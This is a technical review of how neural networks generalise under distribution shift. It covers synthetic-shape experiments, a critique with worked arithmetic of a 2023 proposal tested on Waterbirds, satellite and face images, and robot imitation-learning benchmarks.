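With computer-drawn images, the network receives only pixels, but the experimenter knows every factor used to generate them and can change one at a time. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) recommends synthetic images for isolating the effect of a single source of variation.

Wiles and colleagues used this approach in 2021 to compare 19 training methods, for which they trained more than 85,000 models. Four of their six datasets show simple objects under controlled conditions. In one of these, dSprites, the model had to say whether a flat shape was a heart, an ellipse or a square, and the shape could be red, green or blue. All nine combinations were equally common in the test images. The training images differed from them in one of three ways:

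- under correlation, each shape had its own colour, apart from a few exceptions;
- under rare values, only a few images were blue;
- under unseen values, no image was blue.

No training method was best in every case. Pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, helped most with rare values. The best method under correlation learned to change the value of the shifted attribute in training images.

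For each kind of shift, Wiles and colleagues usually chose one attribute of a dataset as the label and shifted one other, so their main results can't show which attributes can be shifted with the least harm to generalisation. Comparing datasets doesn't help, because the shifts differ in size. In the tests with values unseen in training, a third of the dSprites test images had a new colour, compared with 80% in another dataset.

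They did swap the roles of shape and colour once, in dSprites, by making colour the label and leaving some shapes out of training. Every method then classified colour almost perfectly on the unseen shapes. When shape was the label, the methods had not classified it perfectly in unseen colours.

These results appear to contradict the 2023 proposal, but they don't properly test it, because they come from different tasks and the proposal compares two shifts within one task. The shift in colour did harm and the shift in shape did none, even though colour is presumably the simpler feature, since a flat colour is the same wherever the shape is, while the shape varies in position, size and angle. (Wiles and colleagues also remark that colour may be easier for a model to predict.) The swap does show that a model with an easy task can withstand a large change in a complicated feature that the task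 doesn't require. A proper test would need a single target that depends on both colour and shape.

### Correlation shifts that are smaller but do more harm

Jeon and colleagues extended this design in 2025 by shifting three attributes in turn. For dSprites, these were shape colour, background colour and shape size. This is closer to what the 2023 proposal needs, but they averaged over the attributes when comparing kinds of shift, so their comparison shows how harmful each kind was but not which attribute was safest to shift.

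Their finding that broken correlations do the most harm is hard to explain with density ratios. The correlated training set for dSprites has 1,091 images, of which about 11 break the pattern. If these are spread evenly over the six mismatched combinations of shape and colour, each combination is about 66 times as common in the test set as in training. For a colour that never appears in training, the ratio is infinite, yet that shift did less harm than the broken correlation.

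Part of the explanation is that the two shifts affect different numbers of test images. Two-thirds show a mismatched pair after the correlation disappears, but only a third show an unseen colour. The other part is that when colour gives the right answer for 99% of the training images, the network can fit nearly all of them without learning shape. Experiments with coloured digits were designed to expose this weakness. When one colour is missing from training, the network can still learn from the remaining colours that colour is irrelevant.

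Jeon and colleagues also shifted several attributes at once. Adding a second shift to a broken correlation hardly lowered accuracy, and rare and unseen values together lowered it less than the broken correlation alone. So the type of shift had a large effect in these experiments, and a rule based only on how simple the shifted feature is would not account for it.

### Predicting every factor at once

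A shape classifier can only choose from a fixed set of shapes, but a network that outputs numbers can in principle predict values beyond those in its training data. In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) trained more than 2,000 models to estimate all the factors behind an image, such as size, position and colour. Their 17 approaches ranged from plain supervised networks to methods that try to separate the factors without labels.

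The tests used four sets of images: dSprites, Shapes3D (a coloured object in a room), MPI3D (photographs of objects on a robotic finger) and CelebGlow (generated faces that vary in smile, age and hair colour). About 30% of the images were used for training. The score is R², which is 100 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. ResNet-50, a standard image network, scored as follows when trained from scratch.

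| Images | No shift | New combinations | Values in between | Values beyond the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 92.7 | 56.5 | 82.1 | 56.9 |
| Shapes3D | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 62.8 |
| CelebGlow | 99.3 | 79.5 | 89.3 | 48.6 |
| MPI3D | 100.0 | 26.3 | 29.4 | 22.0 |

In the "new combinations" column, every value of every factor occurs in training, but not in every combination. In dSprites, each training image had at least one factor at the low end of its range, such as one of the first three horizontal positions. The test images had none of these low values.

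In these tests, good performance without a shift is a poor guide to performance with one. Shapes3D and MPI3D both have scores of 100.0 without a shift (first column), but on new combinations Shapes3D stays at 100.0 while MPI3D falls to 26.3. Schott and colleagues suggest that Shapes3D is easier because the floor, walls and object are always in roughly the same place, so a network can read each colour from a fixed spot. In MPI3D it has to find the robotic finger first. The same kind of factor can therefore be easy or hard to generalise depending on how it appears in the pixels.

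Pretraining had mixed effects. On MPI3D, it raised ResNet-50's score from 22.0 to 54.1 for values outside the training range, but slightly lowered its score on new combinations, from 26.3 to 23.8. On computer-drawn versions of the same scenes, the score outside the training range fell from 14.9 to 11.2 with pretraining. These results are from 2021 and come from networks much smaller than today's leading models.

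### Which predictions fail when one factor shifts

Schott and colleagues then arranged the test images so that only one factor had unseen values, and scored each factor separately. Estimates of the other factors were about as accurate as they were without a shift, although their accuracy varied more between models. Most of the error was in the shifted factor. If a network had seen hearts only at small and medium sizes, it could still locate a large heart but would misjudge its size.

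Networks that learned a factor almost perfectly within the training range failed to estimate it outside that range. Their estimates mostly stayed within the training range, closer to the training average than the true values were. On three of the four datasets, different networks also made similar errors.

For the 2023 proposal, it therefore matters a great deal whether the model has to predict the shifted feature. If an experimenter compares a shift in the label with a shift in something else, the model may generalise worse under the label shift even if the label is the simpler of the two. The regression experiment avoids this problem because the target depends on both x and y but is neither of them.

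Schott and colleagues also compared the factors by how much harm each did when it alone went beyond its range. On MPI3D, the height of the camera had a large effect. They explain this by the fact that moving the camera changes where everything else appears in the image. But the held-out ranges also differ greatly in size. To see how much this matters, imagine a network that is perfect within the training range and otherwise answers with the nearest value it has seen. Its R² for the shifted factor follows from simple arithmetic:

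| Shifted factor in MPI3D | Values in training | Values in the test | R² of the imaginary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal axis | 0–35 | 36–39 | 94 |
| Object colour | 0–4 | 5 | 66 |
| Background colour | 0–1 | 2 | −50 |
| Camera height | 0–1 | 2 | −50 |

The network makes the same kind of mistake in all four rows, yet shifting one factor appears to do little harm and shifting two others appears to do severe harm. Camera height has only three possible values, so one step beyond the training range is as long as the range itself. Density ratios can't correct for such differences in shift size because they are infinite in every row. A ranking of factors from this experiment would reflect the test ranges as much as the simplicity of the factors.

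The scores without a shift could hardly have predicted such a ranking anyway. ResNet-50 scored 100.0 on MPI3D, averaged over seven factors, which means it estimated all of them almost perfectly. Any effect of differences in simplicity between the factors would have to show up within a fraction of a point. Detecting it might be possible, since the gaps in the regression experiment were also tiny, but it would take very precise measurements.

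dSprites has the opposite problem, an error that has nothing to do with complexity. A square looks the same after a quarter turn, so no network can tell from the image which of the two angles is the intended one. When Schott and colleagues limited the angles to less than 90 degrees, ResNet-50's score without a shift rose from 92.7 to 100.0. Anyone who ranked features by their error on fresh images would have called orientation complex in the original set, when much of the error came from ambiguous labels. The generalisation gap is less vulnerable to this, provided the network doesn't memorise the ambiguous training labels.

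### Newer images and newer models

Image generators now allow graded tests on more realistic pictures. *CNS-Bench* (2025) has 192,168 images, made with the generator Stable Diffusion, of objects from ImageNet's classes under 14 kinds of shift at six strengths. But two different shifts may not be equally large at the same strength level, and we can't tell from the test images alone how common each condition was in a classifier's training data.

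That second problem is greater for general-purpose models. Jeon and colleagues included several in their comparison without training them on the datasets. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, named 92.8% of the dSprites shapes correctly. Its score is the same for every shift in the study because the shifts were in training sets that GPT-4o never used. To test the 2023 proposal on such a model, an experimenter would need to know how often each feature occurred in its original training data, or retrain it on data with known proportions.

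## Tests on image benchmarks: birds, satellite images and faces

Photographs are a harder test of the 2023 proposal than drawn shapes, because no experimenter decided how complicated their features would be. Simchowitz and colleagues ran three tests of this kind, on the Waterbirds images, on satellite photographs and on the celebrity faces of CelebA. In each test they first trained networks on auxiliary tasks to find out which of two features was simpler. The networks had these accuracies, in percent:

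| Images | Simple feature | Training → test | Complex feature | Training → test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 100 → 96 | Bird type | 100 → 88 |
| Satellite | Region | 74 → 69 | Land use | 71 → 59 |
| Faces, first pair | Bald | 99.1 → 98.8 | Big lips | 80.0 → 71.6 |
| Faces, second pair | Pale skin | 97.0 → 96.7 | Narrow eyes | 91.5 → 87.5 |

In every pair, the simple feature has both the smaller gap and the smaller error on test images, so the result is the same under either definition of "generalisation error".

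They then trained a network on a main task and changed the mix of test images, one feature at a time. For Waterbirds, the main task was to name the type of bird. They varied the share of waterbirds while holding the share of land backgrounds fixed, and then did the reverse.

The satellite photographs come from Functional Map of the World (FMoW). Each shows one of 62 kinds of land or building use, such as a shopping mall or a road bridge, in one of five regions of the world. The network had to name the land use. The experimenters shifted land use by varying the share of zoos, and shifted region by varying the share of images from Africa.

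The face experiments used new targets built from pairs of attributes. Under OR, the right answer is yes if the person is bald, has big lips, or both. Under XOR ("exclusive or"), it is yes if exactly one of these is true. Networks were trained on these targets, then tested on images in which the share of each attribute varied. A repeat of the experiment used pale skin and narrow eyes.

In all three tests, accuracy changed less when the simpler feature shifted, which fits the proposal. The paper shows the size of the changes only in plots, which average four replicates. When the mix of images changes, accuracy can also change for reasons other than the simplicity of the feature.

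### What a change of proportions measures

Let a_LW be the network's accuracy on landbirds over water, with the first letter for the bird and the second for the background, and name the other three combinations in the same way. Let w be the share of waterbirds and p the share of land backgrounds. If bird and background are unrelated in the test images, the overall accuracy is

(1 − w)·[p·a_LL + (1 − p)·a_LW] + w·[p·a_WL + (1 − p)·a_WW]

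Raising p from 0 to 1 then changes it by

(1 − w)(a_LL − a_LW) + w(a_WL − a_WW)

The first term is the gain for landbirds when the background changes from water to land, and the second is the loss for waterbirds. If the network uses the background to identify the bird, the terms have opposite signs and partly cancel.

*Model Patching* (2020) gives all four accuracies for a ResNet-50 trained with ERM on Waterbirds:

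| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 98.9% | 75.1% |
| Waterbird | 72.7% | 95.0% |

The network depends on the background: it gets 27% of waterbirds wrong over land but only 5% over water. This dependence barely affects overall accuracy if half the birds are waterbirds. Replacing every water background with a land background then changes the accuracy by only 0.5 × 23.8 − 0.5 × 22.2 = 0.8 points, because the effects on waterbirds and landbirds nearly cancel.

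A correlation shift reveals the dependence. Suppose the totals for each bird and background stay the same, but a fraction δ of all images moves from landbird-on-land to landbird-on-water, and the same fraction from waterbird-on-water to waterbird-on-land. The accuracy then falls by

δ·(a_LL + a_WW − a_LW − a_WL)

The expression in brackets adds the two effects of the background, and is 46.0 points for this network. If half the birds are waterbirds and half the backgrounds are land, moving every bird from its matching background to the other one makes δ 0.5. This lowers accuracy by 23 points, almost thirty times the effect of replacing all the water with land.

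The cancellation can even make a network that relies less on the background look more sensitive to it. *Model Patching* also has results for two methods designed to reduce such reliance. Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced for deep networks, minimises the loss on whichever combination of bird and background is currently worst. CAMEL, the paper's own method, generates a copy of each training image with the other kind of background and trains the network to give the same answer for both. With half waterbirds, the formulas give these changes in accuracy, in points:

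| Training method | Land backgrounds go from 0% to 100% | All birds go from matching to mismatched backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | +0.8 | −23.0 |
| Group DRO | +3.2 | −7.4 |
| CAMEL | +0.3 | −0.2 |

ERM is three times as sensitive as group DRO to the correlation shift, although it appears about four times as resilient in tests of background frequency alone.

The degree of cancellation depends on the network and the data. *Model Patching* also reports ERM results for hair colour in CelebA, with a training set in which most blond people are women and most others are men. The network classified 98% of blond women correctly but only 60% of blond men. Among people with other hair colours, it classified 98% of men correctly but only 81% of women. If half the people are blond, replacing all the women with men lowers accuracy by 10.6 points, while moving everyone from the common pairing of hair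 and gender to the rare one lowers it by 27.5. The shift in gender frequency therefore understates the problem here too, though much less than for the birds.

### The proportions held fixed can decide the ranking

The same arithmetic applies to a shift in bird type. With the *Model Patching* accuracies, and bird and background still unrelated,

- raising land backgrounds from 0% to 100% changes accuracy by 23.8 − 46.0·w points,
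- raising waterbirds from 0% to 100% changes it by 19.8 − 46.0·p points.

The harm from shifting one feature therefore depends on the level at which the experimenter holds the other one. Three plausible choices give very different comparisons:

| Shares held fixed | Waterbirds | Land | Effect of shifting background | Effect of shifting bird type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the benchmark's test set | 22% | 50% | +13.7 | −3.2 |
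| As in the training set | 23% | 74% | +13.1 | −14.3 |
| Half and half | 50% | 50% | +0.8 | −3.2 |

In the first row, a shift in the background matters about four times as much as a shift in bird type, the opposite of what Simchowitz and colleagues found. In the second row, the two matter nearly equally. The network is clearly more resilient to shifts in the background only in the third row. The network and the complexity of its features are the same in every row. The paper doesn't state the levels at which it held the two shares.

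The paper also does not state how birds and backgrounds were paired. With 22% waterbirds and 50% land backgrounds, the accuracy of the *Model Patching* network could be anywhere from 81% (every waterbird on land) to 91% (every waterbird on water). If the pairing changed as the experimenters varied the share of waterbirds or of land backgrounds, the curves would partly reflect a correlation shift. It was possible to control the pairing, because Simchowitz and colleagues used public code from Sagawa and colleagues, who say that it includes scripts for changing the relative sizes of the four groups.

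The sizes of the shifts may also have differed. Suppose that when one feature shifted, the other kept its training-set shares. If every bird becomes a waterbird and the pairing with backgrounds is random, 74% of test images show a waterbird on land, compared with 1.2% in training, a density ratio of 63. The largest ratio a background shift can produce under the same conditions is 20. A larger drop for bird type would then be unsurprising even if the two features were equally complex.

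These calculations use the group accuracies of a different network from the one in the 2023 paper, and such figures vary a lot between runs. ERM's accuracy on the worst combination was 72.7% in *Model Patching*, 66.9% in *RealPatch* (2022) and 60.0% with the settings that Simchowitz and colleagues copied. Sagawa and colleagues also tried a much stronger penalty on large weights, which reduced this accuracy to 21.3%, and stopping after one pass through the data, which reduced it to 6.7%. Average accuracy on the training mix stayed above 93% throughout. The exact entries in the table would therefore change for another network, but the cancellation would occur in any network that uses the background as a clue.

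Newer work finds the same weakness when a combination is entirely missing from training. *Feature Matching Intervention* (2025) divided Waterbirds into its four combinations of bird and background and held one out for testing (landbirds on water, according to the paper's text). ERM classified 54.8% of those images correctly, slightly better than chance.

### Whether the auxiliary test was free of shift

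The 88% for bird type in the first table is surprisingly low. Simchowitz and colleagues measured it on a test set that they describe as having the same distribution as the training set. They took their network and training settings from Sagawa and colleagues, whose classifier reached 97.3% with the four combinations weighted as in the training set. A nine-point difference is hard to attribute to chance when the network and training settings are the same.

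The group accuracies suggest an explanation. The *Model Patching* network would score

- 96.8% on the training mix,
- 89.4% if each bird and background stayed as common as in training but the link between them disappeared,
- 86.3% on the benchmark's own test set, which also has more water backgrounds.

The reported 88% lies between the last two. Perhaps the sampled test set matched the training set in how common waterbirds and land backgrounds were, but not in how often they appeared together. This is only an inference from the numbers, because the paper doesn't describe the sampling in detail.

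If this is right, the test of simplicity contained a strong correlation shift, although it was meant to measure generalisation without any shift. The bird classifier would have lost accuracy because the background was no longer a reliable clue, and the background classifier could have lost accuracy in the same way if it used the bird as a clue. The 97.3% for birds and the 96% for backgrounds may come from different mixes, so we cannot conclude from them that bird type is the simpler feature.

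The background is probably easier to learn than the bird, but perhaps by less than the eight points in the table. A background classifier that was right on 99% of matching images and 93% of mismatched ones would score 96% if the two kinds were equally common. On the training mix, where 95% of images match, it would score 98.7%, which is 1.4 points above Sagawa and colleagues' bird classifier.

### Bird type is also the label

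The main Waterbirds test would be confounded even with a clean measure of simplicity, because it compares a shift in the label, bird type, with a shift in a feature that the network doesn't have to predict.

Suppose a classifier ignores the background completely and correctly labels 98% of landbirds and 90% of waterbirds, an imbalance that would be natural if the training set had three times as many landbirds. Its accuracy falls by eight percentage points when the test set changes from all landbirds to all waterbirds, but stays the same when the backgrounds change. This difference depends only on which feature the network has to predict, though it could be mistaken for greater robustness to shifts in the simpler feature. It would be the same even if the background were a hundred times harder to learn than the bird.

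Swapping the roles of the two features would show whether simplicity or the choice of label explains the result. Simchowitz and colleagues had already trained a network to identify the background, so they would only have needed to test it on the same shifted mixes. A background shift should still hurt that network less if simplicity matters, but more if the label matters. When Wiles and colleagues swapped shape and colour in their drawn images, the outcome changed with the label, which is a reason to take the label explanation seriously.

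Some images are also harder than others for any network, whatever its training data. If a shift adds more of these hard images, accuracy falls even if the network handles the change as well as possible. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for distribution shift that includes FMoW, describes a control for this. In one of its tasks, networks find the heads of wheat plants in photographs of fields. A network trained on European fields scored 77.1% on new European images and 51.2% on images from other continents, a difference of 26 points. The researchers then replaced part of the training set with half of the images from the other continents, keeping the set the same size. A network trained on this new set scored 63.3% on the remaining half, compared with 49.6% for the original network.

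Judging by the control, the shift itself accounts for about 14 points. Much of the rest is probably due to harder images. Even the network trained on similar photographs had difficulty with two sets from one American site, because the contrast was strong and leaves hid wheat heads.

The same control would work for all three vision tests. For Waterbirds, it would mean training one network on the original mix and another on the same number of images from the shifted mix, then testing both on the shifted mix. The 2023 paper describes no such comparison, so its curves don't separate the harm from the shift from the difficulty of the images.

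### Zoos, Africa and two test sets

Shifting the label in the satellite images raises an additional problem, because the experimenters shifted only one of its 62 values, zoos. If zoos rise from 2% to 50% of the images, accuracy changes by 0.48 times the difference between the network's accuracy on zoos and its accuracy on everything else. If its accuracy on everything else is 58%, the shift raises overall accuracy by 13 points when the network recognises 85% of zoos and lowers it by 13 points when it recognises 31%. Shifting a category that the network recognises about as accurately as the rest would change almost nothing. The result therefore depends largely on how well the network recognises zoos, and is little evidence of how complex land use is as a feature. Testing the proposal would require repeating the shift for many categories and regions and comparing the typical effects.

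The auxiliary tasks are also hard to compare because one network chooses among five regions and the other among 62 land uses. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time for region and 1.6% for land use, so part of the advantage for region may come from having fewer wrong answers. Grouping the land uses into five broad classes would make the comparison fairer.

The choice of test set matters too. According to *Suitability Filter* (2025), the standard training set has 76,863 images from 2002 to 2013. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) describes an in-distribution test set of 11,327 images from the same years and another test set of 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018. The 2023 paper says only that it used the standard training and test sets. If it tested on the later images, the auxiliary tasks would again have measured generalisation under a shift, in this case between time periods.

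It would also affect the main result, because accuracy varies much more by region in the later images. In *WILDS*, an ERM network's average accuracy is 6.7 points lower on the later images than on the earlier ones, but its worst-region accuracy is 26.0 points lower. The gap between average and worst-region accuracy is therefore about 19 points wider in the later images. In *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness* (2022), another ERM network scored 55.6% on average and 34.8% in the worst region on the later images, a gap of about 21 points. If the two networks are similar, the worst region in the earlier images was only about two points below average.

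Accuracy on the later images is usually lowest in Africa. Filling the test set with African images would therefore lower accuracy by about 21 points if the images came from 2016 to 2018, but by at most two points if they came from the training years. Simchowitz and colleagues could have found region a safe feature to shift only because they used the earlier images.

The drop in Africa may also have causes other than how the region looks. Africa has a very different mix of land uses from other regions, and it has the second-fewest training images, after Oceania. Simchowitz and colleagues held the distribution of land use fixed while they varied the share of African images, which should remove the difference in land use if they matched all 62 categories. But resampling the test set couldn't correct for the small number of training images. A network that has seen few African images may do badly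 on them even if it would have learned the region easily from more data.

Researchers still treat region as a serious source of failure on this benchmark. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) scores methods on FMoW by their accuracy in the worst region and by the drop in accuracy from in-distribution validation images to later test images. There is no corresponding score for the worst land use, so we cannot tell from these scores whether a shift in region or in land use does more harm.

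### Rare attributes among the faces

The CelebA test has the best design of the three because its target depends on both attributes but is not the same as either. In practice, though, the test is weakened by how rare the simple attributes are. In the dataset's labels, about 2% of people are bald, 4% have pale skin, 12% have narrow eyes and 24% have big lips.

Baldness and pale skin qualify as simple attributes mainly because they are rare, which leaves few positive cases to get wrong. A program that labelled every photograph "not bald" would be right about 98% of the time, and the trained network was right 98.8% of the time. For pale skin, the corresponding figures are about 96% and 96.7%. Rarity also partly explains the small gaps between training and test accuracy, since a network that nearly always predicts that an attribute is absent will have nearly the same accuracy on any sample in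 which the attribute is equally rare.

For the two complex attributes, always answering no appears to beat the network. At the rates above, it would score about 76% for big lips and 88% for narrow eyes, while the network scored 71.6% and 87.5% on the test images. The most likely explanation is that both labels are more common in the standard test images than in the collection as a whole. If a third of the test images had the label for big lips, always answering no would score 76% in training and 67% in the test, and the network would be four or five points better in both. Most of the network's 8.4-point gap would then come from the label being more common in the test images, and little from a failure to generalise.

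The rarity of baldness also affects the targets. XOR gives the same answer as "big lips" for everyone who isn't bald, which is 98% of people, and OR agrees with it even more often. The network's training task was therefore very close to identifying big lips, so this test has the same confound as the Waterbirds test. Shifting the complex attribute, big lips, changes the label for nearly everyone, while shifting the simple one, baldness, at first changes it for very few.

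OR also makes yes the right answer for anyone who is bald, whatever their lips look like, so a network that recognises baldness can't be wrong about them. Adding bald people to the test set therefore hides its mistakes about lips.

A calculation shows how much these details matter. Imagine two networks that detect baldness and big lips separately and then combine the results. Both are right about baldness in 98.8% of cases and about lips in 71.6%, when 2% of people are bald and a third have big lips. The first is equally likely to be wrong whether the attribute is present or absent. The second mostly errs by missing attributes that are present. It overlooks 65% of big lips and 30% of bald heads, with few false alarms. If the attributes and the errors are independent, raising each attribute from 0% to 100% has these effects, in points:

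| Imaginary network | OR: bald | OR: big lips | XOR: bald | XOR: big lips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally many errors either way | +28 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mostly misses | +4 | −53 | −13 | −54 |

The two networks have the same accuracy on both attributes, so the auxiliary tasks would rank the attributes identically. With the first network, OR is far more sensitive to a shift in the simple attribute, though that shift improves performance, and XOR isn't sensitive to either shift. With the second, a shift in the complex attribute is much more harmful under both targets, as in the 2023 paper. One would expect the pattern that Simchowitz and colleagues found from a network that often overlooks big lips. A table of misses and false alarms for each attribute would show whether a network does this, but overall accuracy can't.

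XOR provides some evidence for the proposal. A network that used only lips would do almost as well in training as one that used both lips and baldness. But on a test set of bald people, every correct judgement about lips would give the wrong answer, and accuracy would fall from about 72% to 28%. If shifts in baldness barely reduced accuracy under XOR, the network must have learned to use baldness from the 2% of training images that show it. This fits the idea that networks learn simple features well even from few examples.

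Resampling photographs to change how common one attribute is also changes how common others are. Nearly all the bald people in CelebA are men, so a test set with many bald people has many men, and probably more older people. Holding the share of big lips fixed doesn't prevent this. The simple shift therefore doesn't test baldness alone, though if it did little harm despite the other changes, the result is somewhat more impressive.

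Common attributes would avoid most of these problems. The labels "male" and "high cheekbones" each apply to 40% to 50% of the people in the collection. In the 2023 paper's list, accuracy falls from 98.9% in training to 97.9% on test images for "male", and from 89.8% to 87.6% for "high cheekbones", so "male" is simpler by either reading. An XOR of the two would depend heavily on both, and neither is rare enough to make the network's results look better than they are. The 40 attributes form 780 pairs, of which Simchowitz and colleagues tested two, chosen for their large differences in generalisation. Testing all pairs of reasonably common attributes would show how often the simpler one is safer to shift, and whether the advantage grows with the difference in simplicity.

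## Tests on robots trained by imitation

Imitation learning trains a network, called a policy, to choose the action that an expert took in each recorded situation. The policy then controls the robot, so its actions affect which situations the robot encounters next.

A slightly wrong movement can take the robot to a position that no expert recording contains, where the next movement is more likely to be wrong too. Mistakes add up even without this effect. If each step has a 1% chance of an unrecoverable mistake, a policy completes a 60-step task 55% of the time, and if the chance is 2%, it completes the task 30% of the time. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) gives this compounding as one reason to test robot policies under changed conditions as well as familiar ones.

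Compounding errors also put robots outside the scope of the 2023 paper's theorem, which bounds the average squared error over a fixed distribution of cases. A robot carrying a heavier load gets into different positions, so the distribution of cases doesn't stay fixed.

### A simulated arm that pushes a cube

Simchowitz and colleagues tested their proposal on a simulated robot arm that has to push a cube to a fixed target within 60 steps. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws the cube's mass from a normal distribution with mean 60 and standard deviation 15, and the damping of the joints (their resistance to motion) from one with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. The policy receives both numbers, along with the positions of the arm and the cube.

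The policy learned from 1,000 episodes performed by a separate expert network, which had learned the task by trial and error. The experimenters then increased the standard deviation of one property at a time. The policy's success rate fell less when they widened the distribution of mass.

This is a better test than the ones on photographs because the policy doesn't have to predict either property. The simulator also samples the two properties independently, so a shift in one leaves the other unchanged.

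To measure simplicity, the experimenters trained networks to predict the next state of the arm and cube. Predicting the mass itself would have been trivial, because the networks received it as an input. One network learned from 100 expert episodes in which only the mass varied, and the other from 100 in which only the damping varied. The mean squared error was 0.081 for mass and 0.237 for damping, so the experimenters treated mass as the simple feature.

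The appendix gives these as errors on the training sets, although the experimenters also generated test sets. This may be a mistake. If the appendix is correct, the numbers measure how closely each network fitted its training data, not generalisation error on either reading. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the variance of the next state. If that variance was 2.9 times as large in the damping episodes, both networks left the same share of it unexplained.

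The two shifts have no common unit either. Density ratios don't help, because they are infinite for both. Multiplying both standard deviations by the same factor would not guarantee comparable shifts. Tripling them would make 9% of the masses and 5% of the damping values negative, and the experimenter would have to discard or replace those values, which would alter the two distributions by different amounts. Even without that problem, a cube with twice the usual mass and a joint with twice the usual damping might not be equally hard to handle.

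Simchowitz and colleagues suggest that mass is simpler because it matters only while the arm is touching the cube, whereas damping affects every movement. That difference alone could explain the result, even if the policy handles unfamiliar mass and damping equally well. Suppose the arm touches the cube in 20 of the 60 steps, and an unfamiliar mass or damping causes an unrecoverable mistake in 1% of the steps where it matters. The policy then succeeds 82% of the time with an unfamiliar mass and 55% with unfamiliar damping.

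Testing a different pair of properties could help show whether simplicity or exposure matters more. One property would affect every step in a simple way, such as a constant factor that scales all motor commands. The other would act briefly and in a complicated way, such as friction that varies from patch to patch on the cube. If simplicity matters more, shifting the first property should harm performance less than shifting the second.

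Running the expert under the same shifts would also help. The expert presumably learned under the original distributions too, so it may fail with very heavy cubes or very stiff joints. If it does, the policy's failures in those conditions are weak evidence about imitation.

### The same patterned paper on a wall and a table

Larger studies of robots rank many kinds of change by how much harm they do, but they don't measure which features are simple. Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, tested a real robot that picks up a named object, such as a drinks can, from a counter. Its policy had learned from more than 115,000 human demonstrations of 13 skills, and it succeeded 91.7% of the time under familiar conditions. The experimenters then changed one factor at a time. They ran 12 trials of each new variant,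 which gives the following counts:

| What changed | Successful trials | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 32 of 36 | 88.9% |
| Lighting | 20 of 24 | 83.3% |
| Distracting objects | 29 of 36 | 80.6% |
| Table texture | 19 of 36 | 52.8% |
| Camera angle | 11 of 24 | 45.8% |

The first three results are too close to rank with so few trials, but new table textures and camera angles clearly did more harm.

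The most informative comparison is between background and table, because the experimenters used the same patterned paper for both. Putting it on the wall behind the counter lowered success by 3 points, while putting it on the counter lowered success by 39. A network trained to name the pattern would probably find this about equally easy in either place. If simplicity, as measured by that kind of auxiliary task, determined robustness, the two changes would have similar effects, so something else must explain most of the difference. Possible explanations are that the training data contained many backgrounds but only three tables, and that the counter surrounds the object the policy has to locate and grasp.

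The camera result shows a different problem with the proxy: it can only be meaningful for features that vary in the training data. The robot's head, which holds the camera, kept the same pose in every demonstration. A network trained to predict head pose would always be right, so head pose would be the simplest feature by this measure, yet changing it did the most harm.

### Newer models and benchmarks

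Much of the newer work uses LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten vision-language-action models, which receive camera images and a written instruction and output movements. They applied seven kinds of change, one at a time. Wang and colleagues ran the same changes on six newer models for *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, including two that also learn to predict video. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) has its own set of 42 changes and covers 17 policies. Averaged over the models in each study, the success rates in percent were:

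| What changed | Fei and colleagues, 10 models | Wang and colleagues, 6 models | *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, 17 policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.6 | 97.4 | 89.5 |
| Lighting | 61.0 | 95.4 | 88.6 |
| Background or surface texture | 67.5 | 87.8 | 87.1 |
| Robot's starting position | 30.5 | 60.4 | 64.9 |
| Camera | 28.5 | 58.3 | 19.4 |

(In *LIBERO-Pro2.0* the lighting changes partway through an episode, while the other changes in the table apply from the start.)

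In all three studies, changes to the camera and the robot's starting position did much more harm than changes in lighting. Lighting is almost a solved problem for the newer models, but they still fail about 40% of the time after a change in camera or starting position. New surface textures also did little harm in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, but a new table texture was the second most harmful change for the real robot in 2023.

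The order doesn't hold for every model. Lighting did more harm than the starting position for two of the ten models in *LIBERO-Plus*, NORA and WorldVLA. Both use only a camera outside the robot. Many of the others also use a camera on the robot's wrist, and its close-up view changes less when the lighting changes. When Fei and colleagues replaced the outside view with black frames, models with a wrist camera still succeeded in 43% to 67% of trials.

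Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCasa-Shift*, used longer kitchen tasks, such as rinsing a sink and washing lettuce. They tested one policy, GR00T N1.5, and paired every disturbed episode with an undisturbed one that was otherwise identical. The policy succeeded in 73.8% of undisturbed episodes. Each kind of disturbance had three strengths, and success fell by these amounts, in points:

| Disturbance | Weak | Medium | Strong |
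|---|---|---|---|
| Dimmer light | 1.2 | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| Outside camera turned by up to 2°, 6° or 10° | 0.0 | 18.8 | 13.8 |
| Robot's base displaced | 7.5 | 15.0 | 26.3 |
| Blurred images | 18.8 | 51.3 | 73.8 |

Changes to the camera and starting position again reduced success more than changes to lighting, but blur reduced it most, to zero at full strength. The researchers point out that the strengths aren't comparable between rows, so a milder blur could have ranked anywhere.

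Comparing the paired episodes also reveals changes that the average success rate hides. Turning the camera by up to 2° changed the outcome in 8 of the 80 pairs, but the average stayed the same because four episodes went from success to failure and four from failure to success.

### Variety in the training data

Policies may simply perform best under changes that resemble the variety in their training data. Xie and colleagues tested this in simulation by training policies in 5, 20, 50 or 100 environments, then giving one factor at a time new values. With 5 training environments, the largest drop in success was about 40 points. With 100, every drop was below 10 points.

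In simulation, new backgrounds harmed performance more than new lighting or distracting objects did, but on the real robot they harmed it least of all. Xie and colleagues suggest this is because the real robot's training data included so many backgrounds.

Variety can't be the whole explanation, though. Each simulated environment had its own value of every factor, so a policy trained in five environments had seen five camera positions, five kinds of lighting and five table textures. New camera positions and table textures still did more harm than new lighting. The background, table and object textures also came from the same collection of images, so the simulation repeats the patterned-paper comparison with equal variety in backgrounds and tables. Changing the background again did less harm than changing the table.

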